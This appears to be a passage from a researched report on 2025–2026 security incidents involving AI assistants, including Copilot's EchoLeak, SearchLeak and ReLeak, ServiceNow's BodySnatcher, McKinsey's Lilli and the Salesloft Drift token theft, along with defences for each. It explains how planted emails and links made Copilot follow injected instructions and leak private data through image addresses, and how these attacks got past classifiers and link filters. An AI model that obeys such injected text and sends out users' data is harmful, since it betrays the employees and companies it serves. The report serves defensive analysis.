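| Data within reach | Chat history and whatever Copilot retrieved from mail, files and Teams | Mail, calendar, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Confidential information in internal emails |
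| Exfiltration channel | Image address, through Teams | Image address, through Bing | Image address, saved file link, or code |
| Fix | Before publication | Before publication | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 |
| Known use by attackers | None | None reported by Taler | None |

To exploit EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents. The researchers' test email covered several common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so Copilot would retrieve it for many questions. The model then followed the email's instructions, chose the most sensitive information in its context, and put it in the address of an image, which the employee's browser requested automatically.

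Microsoft had several protections against this, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but these read like directions to the human recipient.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognize every way of writing a link.
- The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Teams, and a Teams service would fetch content from any address it received.

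Ravia wrote that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. They call it "real-world" because companies were using the product, but Microsoft confirmed to the researchers that no customers were affected.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a program with more rights to act for it. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file in the same way. The employee is allowed to read the company's internal files, but an email from outside should not gain access to them just because it is in the employee's mailbox.

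SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Microsoft's software made images harmless only after the answer was finished, but the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so the image request went out before the protection took effect. The browser's list of approved domains included Bing, which can fetch an image from any address a user supplies. Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's site, with the stolen data in the address.

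Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference to the required click, which only Microsoft counted as a mitigating factor.

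In Taler's example, only the title of one email leaked, but it contained a security code. A limit on the number of exported records would not detect such a leak. But a login code or password reset link may let a thief take over the employee's account and then export everything the account's role allows.

ReLeak is a set of three attacks from the research team behind EchoLeak, which belonged to Aim Security in 2025 and is now Cato AI Labs, part of Cato Networks. Each attack began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. One used an image address and again sent the data through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Another used a saved file link and the third used code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox,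 the isolated environment for running code, but the block failed.

### Whether attackers used ReLeak

Some headlines suggested that criminals were already using ReLeak. Fadilpašić (2026) called it a "campaign" in the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, a word that security writers normally use for a series of real attacks. SearchLeak caused similar confusion in June. The social media headline for *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* (Okemwa, 2026) credited "attackers", while the accompanying summary credited researchers.

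The evidence indicates that ReLeak was only a demonstration. Nexo Causal reports that Cato's researchers created the attacks to look for weaknesses and develop defenses, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that Cato knows of no exploitation by others. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft says no customers were affected.

Nobody has presented evidence of a theft. Microsoft's statement is more informative than Cato's, because Microsoft can examine activity on its own servers and Cato can't. But Microsoft has an interest in reassuring customers, and a real leak could easily go unnoticed, as in the Supabase case.

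### Permission to read and permission to send

An assistant that uses private data and contacts outside services needs two different permission decisions:

read(user, item) → allow or deny

send(user, item, destination) → allow or deny

Permission to send data depends on the destination, which permission to read does not take into account. A finance employee may read the quarterly results before publication and send them to the company's auditor, but may not send them to a stranger's website. A firm that checks only the right to read treats both destinations alike.

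Rovo and Copilot applied the user's permissions when they read data, but their controls on sending it out were much weaker. PromptArmor found no restriction on the addresses that Rovo composed. Microsoft restricted the destinations of image requests, but the browser checked only the first domain each request went to. Teams and Bing were approved, and both could pass the data on to an unapproved site.

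A check on where data is sent could stop these attacks, because the attacker controlled only some text and had to rely on the assistant or the browser to deliver the data. The employee never wanted to send it anywhere. The check would do little against a dishonest employee, for whom permission to read already amounts to permission to export, since anyone who can open a document can also copy or photograph it.

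The distinction also matters for firms that let only managers export data in bulk. If a support worker's assistant can view customer records one at a time and open any web address, injected text could make it send those records out one by one, even though the worker has no export permission.

### How far a leak can reach

Respecting the user's permissions does limit the damage. Let *R*(*u*) be everything that user *u* may read, and let *C* be everything in the systems connected to the assistant. If the permission checks work, the data that can leak through the user's assistant is at most

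*R*(*u*) ∩ *C*

This is an advantage over the Supabase demonstration, in which the assistant's connection could read every table. An attacker who reaches a new employee's Rovo or Copilot assistant can get only what that employee is allowed to read. Taler describes the attacker as inheriting the victim's access without logging in, so a leak from an executive's or administrator's account could still be very large.

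Over-shared files widen everyone's reach. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and only four people in human resources may read a salary spreadsheet. An attacker who doesn't know who they are emails 20 employees at random. Even if the injection works every time, the chance that at least one recipient can read the spreadsheet is

1 − (1980/2000 × 1979/1999 × 1978/1998 × 1977/1997) ≈ 4%

If someone then moves the spreadsheet to a folder shared with the whole company, the chance rises to 100%. An attacker could improve the original 4% chance by looking up the names of the human resources staff, but the shared folder makes this unnecessary because any employee's assistant can read the spreadsheet.

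Before assistants, a file in a forgotten shared folder had some protection because few people would come across it. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it in seconds. An employee who asks about salaries doesn't need to know that a salary spreadsheet exists, and neither does an attacker who tells the assistant to look for sensitive information.

A firm can reduce *R*(*u*) by correcting the sharing settings on its files, and *C* by connecting fewer systems. Varonis recommends disconnecting unused integrations, turning off browsing agents that nobody needs, and keeping legal, personnel and financial material out of Rovo. Varonis sells data security services, but customers can take these steps without buying any. The main drawback is that the assistant can no longer help the legal or finance department with its own documents. Varonis reports that customers can't fully uninstall Rovo,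 so they can't avoid the problem by removing it.

### Why fixing one channel at a time has not ended the series

Closing one channel leaves the untrusted text and the private files in place, so an attacker who finds another channel can use both again. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak by June 2026, yet one of the later ReLeak attacks again sent data through Bing. In the meantime, other researchers found related problems. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) used a malicious document to gain continuing control of a Copilot chat. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* described similar control through a malicious Skill, an add-on for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent.

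Data can leave through channels other than the assistant's own tools. Varonis points out that in SearchLeak, Copilot could not reach the internet by itself. The browser requested the image, and Bing contacted the attacker's site. Link previews, logs and connected services can also carry data out. A company would have to find every such route, because any one of them is enough for an attacker.

The fixes have still been useful. SearchLeak needed three separate flaws, and Taler notes that fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Microsoft and Atlassian can also repair an online service for every customer at once. There are no known victims, so the companies may so far have fixed the flaws before attackers used them.

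But that depends on researchers finding the flaws first and on vendors acting quickly. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out the fix by June (Willison, 2025). Atlassian left PromptArmor's report open for more than two months. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion, but the return of the Bing route supports it.

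A broader fix would restrict what an assistant can send out whenever its context contains both untrusted text and private data. For example, while an email from a stranger is in its context, Copilot could show answers without external images and block web requests from its code and other tools. Users would lose some convenience in those conversations, but they could still ask about the email and read the answer. Systems that track where data came from could be more selective, letting an assistant open a public web page when the request contains nothing private.

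## ServiceNow and McKinsey, 2026: chatbot interfaces that did not establish who was calling

Two disclosures in early 2026 described attacks that an outsider could carry out without an employee's help, unlike the Rovo and Copilot attacks, which needed an employee to upload a file, click a link or ask a question. ServiceNow's chatbot interface let an outsider start a session in any user's name. Part of the interface to Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, answered requests without a login.

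A role check can't correct either mistake, because it relies on an earlier step to identify the account. If that step identifies the wrong account, the check applies the wrong person's roles, and if the step is missing, the check has no roles to apply.

### An email address in place of a login

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent is a chatbot that predates the AI agents in the ticket experiment. It matches an employee's message to a topic, a fixed workflow for a task such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can also use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams through the Virtual Agent API. For each message from an outside program, the API has to establish which program is calling and for which user.

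The program identifies itself with a secret that works like a password. To identify the user, companies can turn on automatic account linking, which ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2025) describes. The software looks for the email address from the messaging platform in ServiceNow's user records and, if it finds a match, treats the person as that user. In earlier versions, people had to link their accounts by hand or continue as guests.

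This is fairly safe when the address really comes from Slack, because the employee has already logged in there and can't simply enter a colleague's address. The address is only as reliable as the program that supplies it, so outsiders must not be able to pose as that program.

ServiceNow lost this protection when it added new connections for AI agents. AppOmni found that these connections used the same unchanging secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer with the connections active. Account linking then required only an email address, which meant an outsider with the secret could enter an administrator's address and act as that administrator. Aaron Costello, who discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-12420), called it BodySnatcher.

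| | Employee on ServiceNow's website | Employee in Slack | Outsider using BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of identity | Login, often with a second factor | Earlier login to Slack | None |
| Source of the email address or username | The employee, who then proves it | Slack | The outsider |
| Roles that apply | The employee's | The employee's | Those of whoever owns the address |

Many companies protect ServiceNow with single sign-on, which sends every user through one company-wide login, and with multi-factor authentication, which also requires something like a code from the user's phone. Both take effect when someone logs in, but the API started chatbot sessions without contacting the company's login system. A company could therefore have been vulnerable even if it had given every administrator a hardware security key.

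### A correct role check on a false identity

In RBAC, a session's permissions depend on which user it belongs to. For a session *s*, the vulnerable connections in effect set

user(*s*) = the account with the email address in the request

Even if everything after this step worked correctly, an attacker could still "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform", as ServiceNow puts it in GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026). The attacker's permissions therefore depended on whose address they used, such as a support worker's or an administrator's.

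Reducing the number of administrators would not have helped much, because an attacker needed only one administrator's email address, and work addresses are often easy to guess. BodySnatcher required nothing private from the victim, whereas an attacker who wants to use a manager's token has to steal it first.

### What a general-purpose agent added

AppOmni judged the impersonation flaw a fairly small risk on its own. Virtual Agent could only follow its fixed topics, and its replies went to an address the attacker did not control, so the attacker could send messages but not read the answers. The worst use Costello describes at this stage was messaging a human support worker in an administrator's name to ask for a new account.

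Let *P*(*u*) be the operations that user *u* may perform, and *T* the operations that the chatbot interface can carry out. Someone who impersonates *u* can then perform

*P*(*u*) ∩ *T*

While *T* contained only a few prepared tasks, even an administrator's identity was of limited use.

AI agents made *T* much larger. ServiceNow had built an interface that let other companies' agents give tasks to its own. That interface required a login, but it passed the tasks to a part of Virtual Agent that outsiders could also reach through the older API. From there, a caller could run any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one that the customer had never deployed to a chat channel.

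One of these agents, the Record management agent, came with every installation as an example and could create records in any table at the time. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records, so Costello had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. The agent's tool required approval for each action, but Costello could give that approval in the administrator's name. Costello then reset the new account's password and logged in normally.

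The new account also solved the problem of the unreadable replies, since an administrator can read records directly. Costello's demonstration ended with the login, without a bulk export, but little would have prevented one.

A model that resisted every prompt injection would probably have done the same, because the instruction arrived as a request from the agent's own user. The request also matched the agent's purpose of managing records. As Costello told TechInformed, an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents for powerful or sensitive actions.

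### The fix and the search for victims

Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later, ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the Record management agent from customers' systems. It updated most of the installations it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the fix. ServiceNow disclosed the vulnerability in January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave self-hosting customers time to update.

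ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of attacks before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no known exploitation in January.

ServiceNow was in a good position to look for attacks because it hosts many of the affected systems. But Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether a user was an impostor. An investigator would have to find other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new administrator account with an outside email address. Costello's own demonstration would have left both signs, though a more careful attacker might have avoided leaving the second.

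Replacing the secret stopped outsiders who knew the old one, but AppOmni warns that customers can recreate the same weakness in their own integrations. A separate secret for each customer would limit a leak to one company, but whoever held the secret could still claim to be anyone at that company.

Multi-factor authentication during account linking is a stronger protection and would have stopped Costello from impersonating a user. Administrators can't add it just by changing a setting, because the script that links the accounts also has to carry out the check. It would also bring back some of the inconvenience that automatic linking was meant to remove. A company could reduce this by asking for the second factor only before sensitive actions, such as running an agent that can change accounts. Employees could then check a ticket's status from Slack without interruption.

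AppOmni also recommends turning off unused agents. ServiceNow's management console flags those that nobody has used for more than 90 days. Turning them off takes customers very little effort, and it would have prevented the most dangerous part of the attack at any company that had never used the example agent.

### Lilli's open endpoints

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 so that its consultants could search the firm's research, analyze documents and ask questions about them. By early 2026, more than 70% of the firm used it, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. In February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent to attack Lilli without a login or inside information. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the agent needed two hours and $20 of model use.

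The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts particular requests, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of those 22 endpoints wrote search queries to Lilli's database and had a SQL injection flaw. The programmers had kept the values that users sent separate from the database command, but had inserted the names of the data fields directly into it. CodeWall reported that its agent could use this mistake to read and change the whole production database.

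Lilli may well have had rules about which employee could see which chats. Any such rules did not protect the database, because the endpoint accepted requests without tying them to a user, and the database ran the commands with permissions that covered everyone's data. Supabase's exempt role had caused a similar problem, but there the attacker had to wait for a developer to start the assistant.

### Why this was not prompt injection

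SQL injection and prompt injection both turn an outsider's text into an instruction, but a different component executes it. In Lilli, the database engine did, and it runs any valid command that the connection's permissions allow. The attack did not depend on misleading a language model, so a model more resistant to prompt injection would not have protected Lilli from it.

Programmers can also repair such a flaw completely, which they cannot do with prompt injection. In this case, the repair is to accept only field names from a fixed list. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the vulnerability within hours. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that the problems were "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system."

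However, the database flaw could also have given an attacker control of the model. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says that an attacker could have rewritten them. The attacker could then have replaced the developer's instructions for every consultant at once, whereas the text in an ordinary prompt injection competes with those instructions. For example, the attacker could have removed a rule against revealing certain documents, or added an instruction to include confidential facts in text that consultants would send to clients.

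CodeWall adds that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. That is not always true, since databases can record every change to a table. Whether McKinsey would have noticed depends on what its database recorded and whether anyone reviewed those records.

### Data within reach and data taken

CodeWall reported that its agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages, which Lilli stored as readable text. Employees had used these chats to discuss strategy, client projects, finances and mergers. McKinsey said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

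These accounts can both be true. A query can count the rows in a table without returning any of them, so CodeWall did not need to copy the 46.5 million messages to count them. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous agent exploits SQL injection in McKinsey AI platform Lilli* notes that independent analysts raised this possibility, and that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of what it retrieved. CodeWall says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

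CodeWall counted 728,000 files and said that their names alone were sensitive. But McKinsey said the files themselves were stored separately and were never at risk, according to ig.technology.

| Data | Within reach, according to CodeWall | Public evidence of what CodeWall took |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | No count of messages retrieved |
| Files | 728,000, with names and download addresses | None |
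| User accounts | 57,000 | At least one employee identifier |
| Prompts and model settings | 95 configurations | No count, and no reported changes |

CodeWall benefits from a dramatic account because it sells the kind of testing that found the flaw. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey had read and amended CodeWall's article before agreeing on a publication date. McKinsey therefore had a chance to object to the figures, and it did not dispute them in its public statement. That makes the figures more likely to be roughly right, though they describe what was in the database rather than what left it.

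McKinsey's statement covers client information but does not mention the chat messages themselves, so it doesn't rule out access to messages about internal matters. The finding about other intruders depends on how far back the logs go. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. If the logs cover only the last few months, the investigators could not have seen an earlier theft.

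If the average message took up 2,000 bytes, a full copy of the messages would come to 93 gigabytes, which would probably stand out in network records. A thief who searched for one company's name and copied 50 messages would be much harder to detect, and those 50 could be the most important.

### Conversations as a target

Stored chats are attractive to thieves because they bring together information that a firm otherwise keeps apart. A consultant might paste a client's accounts and meeting notes into one chat, which then holds copies of both. CodeWall's figures work out to about 800 messages per account.

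Export rules like OpenAI's and Anthropic's control only the official ways to get data out of the system, and a flaw in the database or an unprotected endpoint provides another. A firm that builds its own assistant has to protect the database as carefully as the export feature.

Employees also put passwords and keys into chats, which can extend a leak to other systems. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which the security firm Dragos planted unique web addresses and login credentials in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Outsiders later opened some of the addresses and used credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins at AI providers and partly to companies in the supply chain that read customers' prompts without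 authorization. The experiment is unrelated to Lilli, but it is good evidence that strangers obtain secrets from prompts and try to use them.

Keeping fewer conversations reduces what a single flaw can expose. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes this point about another exposure from early 2026, in which logging every interaction made an ordinary configuration mistake more serious. CodeWall put Lilli's use at more than 500,000 prompts a month. With one answer per prompt, keeping messages for only 30 days would leave about a million in the database, or somewhat more if use was higher, which is a small fraction of 46.5 million. However, consultants would lose access to old work, and some firms have to keep records for legal reasons. Firms could instead move older chats to an archive that the assistant's database connection cannot read.

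### False identities and missing ones

The ServiceNow connections accepted a false identity, while Lilli's 22 endpoints required no login, and this difference affects what a company can learn after an attack. An investigator of a BodySnatcher attack would find an administrator's name in the conversation log and might suspect an innocent person. The log of an endpoint without a login may contain only a network address.

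The remedies differ as well. ServiceNow's connections already had an identification step, and it needed better evidence than an email address. For Lilli, the task was to make sure that no endpoint lacked the step. This is hard if programmers have to add the login check to each endpoint separately. Suppose they forget it 1% of the time, independently for each endpoint. With 200 endpoints, the chance of at least one mistake is

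1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A safer design uses a single check in front of the whole server to refuse every request without a valid login, unless someone has deliberately listed the requested endpoint as public. Forgetting to list a public endpoint then blocks legitimate users, who will complain, instead of silently admitting outsiders.

ServiceNow had a problem of this second kind in June 2026. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* (2026) reports that people without a login had queried tables in some customers' systems. The queries at first looked like an attacker's, but the National CIO Review's *ServiceNow Responds to Security Issue After Unauthenticated Access Reports* says that researchers later told ServiceNow they had run queries to confirm the flaw and had kept none of the data. ServiceNow restricted the affected endpoints to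 logged-in users on June 5, though it had received a similar report on April 22.

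## Salesloft Drift, 2025: mass export with a chatbot's stolen tokens

In August 2025, thieves exported customer records from many companies' accounts on Salesforce, a platform for sales and support data. They got in with credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Several victims have confirmed what they lost. By contrast, researchers reported the flaws in Rovo, Copilot, ServiceNow and Lilli, and there is no public evidence that criminals used them.

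The stolen credentials worked directly on Salesforce, so the thieves used no prompt injection and didn't even need to open a chat.

### How Drift came to hold the tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Many also connected it to Salesforce so that details of potential buyers would go straight into their sales records, according to Obsidian Security's *Salesloft Drift Breach* (2026). The connection used OAuth, which in general terms works like this:

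1. An administrator who wants to connect Drift logs in to Salesforce, with a second factor if the company requires one.
2. The administrator approves the access that Drift asks for.
3. Salesforce issues Drift an access token and a refresh token.
4. Drift sends the access token with every request for data.
5. When the access token expires, Drift sends Salesforce the refresh token and receives a new access token.

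In the main OAuth 2.0 standard, Hardt (2012) lists the problems this solves. An application with a company's password can do everything the password allows, and the company can't shut it out without changing the password for every other application. An access token can have a limited scope and lifetime, and the company can revoke it separately.

However, the password and the second factor matter only in the first step. The second factor may stop a thief who tries to log in with a stolen password. But a token is the result of a login that has already succeeded, as SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains, so a thief who copies one skips the login. A stolen refresh token is worse than a stolen access token because it can keep producing new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it.

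Drift held such tokens for each customer that had connected it, so anyone who broke into where Salesloft stored them could reach many companies' data at once.

### From a code repository to customers' records

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated the theft for Salesloft. According to The Hacker News (2025), it found that the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March through June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems during those months, but Mandiant found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance there. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens.

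CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into GitHub, how they moved from there to AWS, or why the tokens were stored in that environment. SpecterOps writes that the code contained AWS access keys, but its account openly mixes reported facts with speculation. In July 2026, Obsidian Security still traced the theft only to a compromise of Salesloft's development environment.

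*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the exports from August 8 to at least August 18. The thieves took support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that they mainly wanted such credentials.

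Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The table gives its timeline in Coordinated Universal Time and lists signs that someone watching the connection might have noticed.

| Time in August 2025 | What the thieves did | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the integration's credential and listed the kinds of record in the system | An unfamiliar network address |
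| 13th, 19:33 | Studied the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them | An unusually large response |
| 14th, over several hours | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team works, and looked up usage limits | Queries that a chatbot has little reason to make |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the cases | Renewed activity after two quiet days |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases from a new address | A bulk export job |
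| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the job | The deletion |

The export job took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and the thieves deleted it 24 seconds later. This removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs.

Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own credentials and found 104 API tokens that customers had shared with its support staff. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. On August 9, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the thieves tried and failed to check whether a different Cloudflare token was valid. They may have found that token in another Drift customer's records. Obsidian Security writes that the thieves used stolen secrets to enter other systems, but Google reports only that they looked for secrets they could use this way.

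### Revocation and the spread to email

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, ending the thieves' access through them. The thieves had exported Cloudflare's data three days earlier, and Cloudflare learned of the problem only on August 23. Salesforce disabled the Drift connection on August 27 and all other Salesloft integrations the next day, according to its *Security Advisories*. The Salesloft integration was working again by September 7, according to SecurityWeek.

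Salesloft at first wrongly indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects the chatbot to mailboxes, and had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and told all Drift customers to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

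### What "potentially affected" covers

BeyondMachines reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". Both could be accurate, since 700 would be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

The word "potentially" matters, because Drift customers had very different experiences:

- Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes a loss of mostly business contact details, sales account information and basic case data.
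- Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.
- The identity company Okta found that someone had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed.

Google's figure may include companies in all these situations. Some later accounts drop the qualification; Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that the thieves compromised the applications of more than 700 organizations. Only 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact by early September, according to The Hacker News, but other victims may have told only their own customers. The number of companies that lost Salesforce data is therefore probably well above 22 and could be well below 700.

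### Why employees' roles made no difference

The thieves sent their requests through the Drift integration, which had its own permissions. A criminal with a stolen ChatGPT login, by contrast, uses an employee's account. A company could therefore have allowed only two managers to export Salesforce records and still had all the records stolen.

An integration typically connects to Salesforce as a particular user. This can be a service account or the account of whoever approved the connection. If *S* is the set of operations that the token's scopes allow and *P*(*u*) is the set that user *u* may perform, the integration can perform

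*S* ∩ *P*(*u*)

Both sets can be much larger than the task requires. In *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack*, Harika (2025), a chief information security officer at a payments company, judged that Drift had access "far beyond chatbot needs". Harika doesn't list the permissions, but Cloudflare's timeline supports the judgment. A chatbot that passes on messages from website visitors may need to create or look up a contact, but it doesn't need to read every support case or export them in bulk.

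The Supabase demonstration had the same weakness, because the assistant's connection could read tables unrelated to tickets. An attacker there had to get text in front of the model and hope that it complied, whereas the Drift thieves had the credential and could choose each query.

### The telephone fraud of the same year

Another group was stealing Salesforce data by telephone. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes callers who had posed as IT support staff since October 2024. They persuaded employees to give them login details or to approve a malicious application, often a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving records in bulk. Some victims received extortion emails, sometimes months after the theft.

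Roles helped more against this fraud, because only an administrator or another user with enough rights could approve the application. If a company gave that right to two people, the callers had to reach one of them or get one of their logins. Training staff to recognize such calls would also have helped. Neither measure would have stopped the Drift thieves, because Drift's customers had already approved a genuine application, perhaps years earlier. The thieves did not need anyone at those companies to make a mistake in August.

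Once the fraudsters' application had a token, however, the two attacks looked much alike in Salesforce, because in each an approved application requested data with a valid token. Resetting the employee's password would not reliably end either attack, so the affected company had to revoke the token.

### Who was responsible

Salesforce said the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its core platform, and Google agreed in its report. Salesloft blamed the compromised GitHub account and said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. Obsidian Security argues that each customer's settings determined how much damage the tokens could do. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologized to its customers.

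Salesforce's statement is well supported, since its software received valid tokens and applied the permissions that came with them. Salesloft's is less convincing because the thieves took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, and keeping them safe was part of the service, even if the chatbot's code had no flaw. Customers could have given the integration fewer permissions, but they couldn't control how Salesloft stored the tokens. Obsidian Security sells tools for monitoring integrations, so it benefits when customers see this as their problem to solve.

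Later thefts suggest that many suppliers share this weakness. From late October 2025, thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer-retention software, and used them to enter Salesforce systems. In June 2026, the market intelligence company Klue discovered a similar breach, which exposed sales data from several security companies (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

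### Narrower permissions

If the integration had lacked permission to read support cases, Salesforce would have rejected the query for them. The thieves would then have missed their main target, the passwords and keys in those cases.

OAuth scopes alone may be too coarse to limit what a stolen token can export. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* shows how one supplier of customer support software combines scopes with user permissions. Its main integration needs a general scope for using Salesforce's API, but connects as a dedicated user who can access only accounts, contacts, users and the organization's own details. The scope would let a thief with Pylon's token send a query for support cases, but the query would fail because the user has no access to them.

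Even with narrower permissions, the thief could still copy every contact the user can see, because permission to look up one contact usually covers the rest. Narrowing permissions would therefore have helped Palo Alto Networks, which lost mostly contact details, less than it would have helped a company whose support cases contained many passwords. Companies can also find and remove credentials in their support cases, which makes stolen data less useful whatever permissions the thief has.

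### Shorter-lived tokens

Short-lived access tokens help only if the thief can't renew them, and a thief with a working refresh token can get a new one whenever they need it. An access token that lasted 15 minutes would have been enough for the export from Cloudflare.

Replacing the refresh tokens regularly is more useful. After the attack, Cloudflare began changing the secrets of all its Salesforce integrations every week. The thieves had access to its system for about 109 hours before they started the main export. If a weekly replacement had fallen at a random time, the chance that it would have interrupted them first is

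109 / 168 ≈ 65%

This estimate is generous. The thieves could have exported the cases on the first evening instead of spending days on preparation. Salesloft would also have had to store the new tokens, and thieves who still had access to that storage could have taken them too.

Some suppliers ask customers for looser settings. Ampersand, which makes software for building integrations, tells customers connecting Salesforce to relax its network restrictions and keep refresh tokens valid until someone revokes them. These settings prevent a connection from failing unexpectedly, but they also make a stolen token more useful to an attacker. Nothing indicates that Drift gave the same instructions.

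### Restricting the network address

The best evidence for any of the remedies comes from Okta, which used Drift and had configured its Salesforce system to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The thieves tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address, and Salesforce refused the connection. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this address restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta sells identity products and benefits from appearing secure, but the control that worked was a Salesforce feature.

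Drift had already published the addresses it used, so its other customers could have set up the same restriction. Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that many companies don't, because the work is manual and requires information from every supplier. Okta also complains that many online services don't offer the feature.

The address restriction has to be precise. Drift ran on AWS, and the thieves used an AWS address for their reconnaissance at Cloudflare, so a rule that accepted all AWS addresses would have let them in. The service also has to check the address on every request for data. Okta says its own login service checks addresses only when a user first logs in, so an application can later renew its tokens from elsewhere.

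Even a precise check would not stop a thief who could send requests from inside Drift's own systems. The Drift thieves had been inside Drift's AWS environment. It is unclear whether they could have sent their queries from there, but they did not do so against Okta, at least.

### Binding the token to a key

A server can also require proof that whoever sends a token holds a particular cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard for this:

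1. The application creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. When it asks for an access token, it signs the request with the private key. The server ties the token to the public key.
3. For every later request, the application signs a new proof, which includes the time, the address of the request and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The server checks the signature and refuses the request if the proof doesn't match the token.

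Unlike a bearer token, a token bound in this way is useless to a thief who copies it without the private key.

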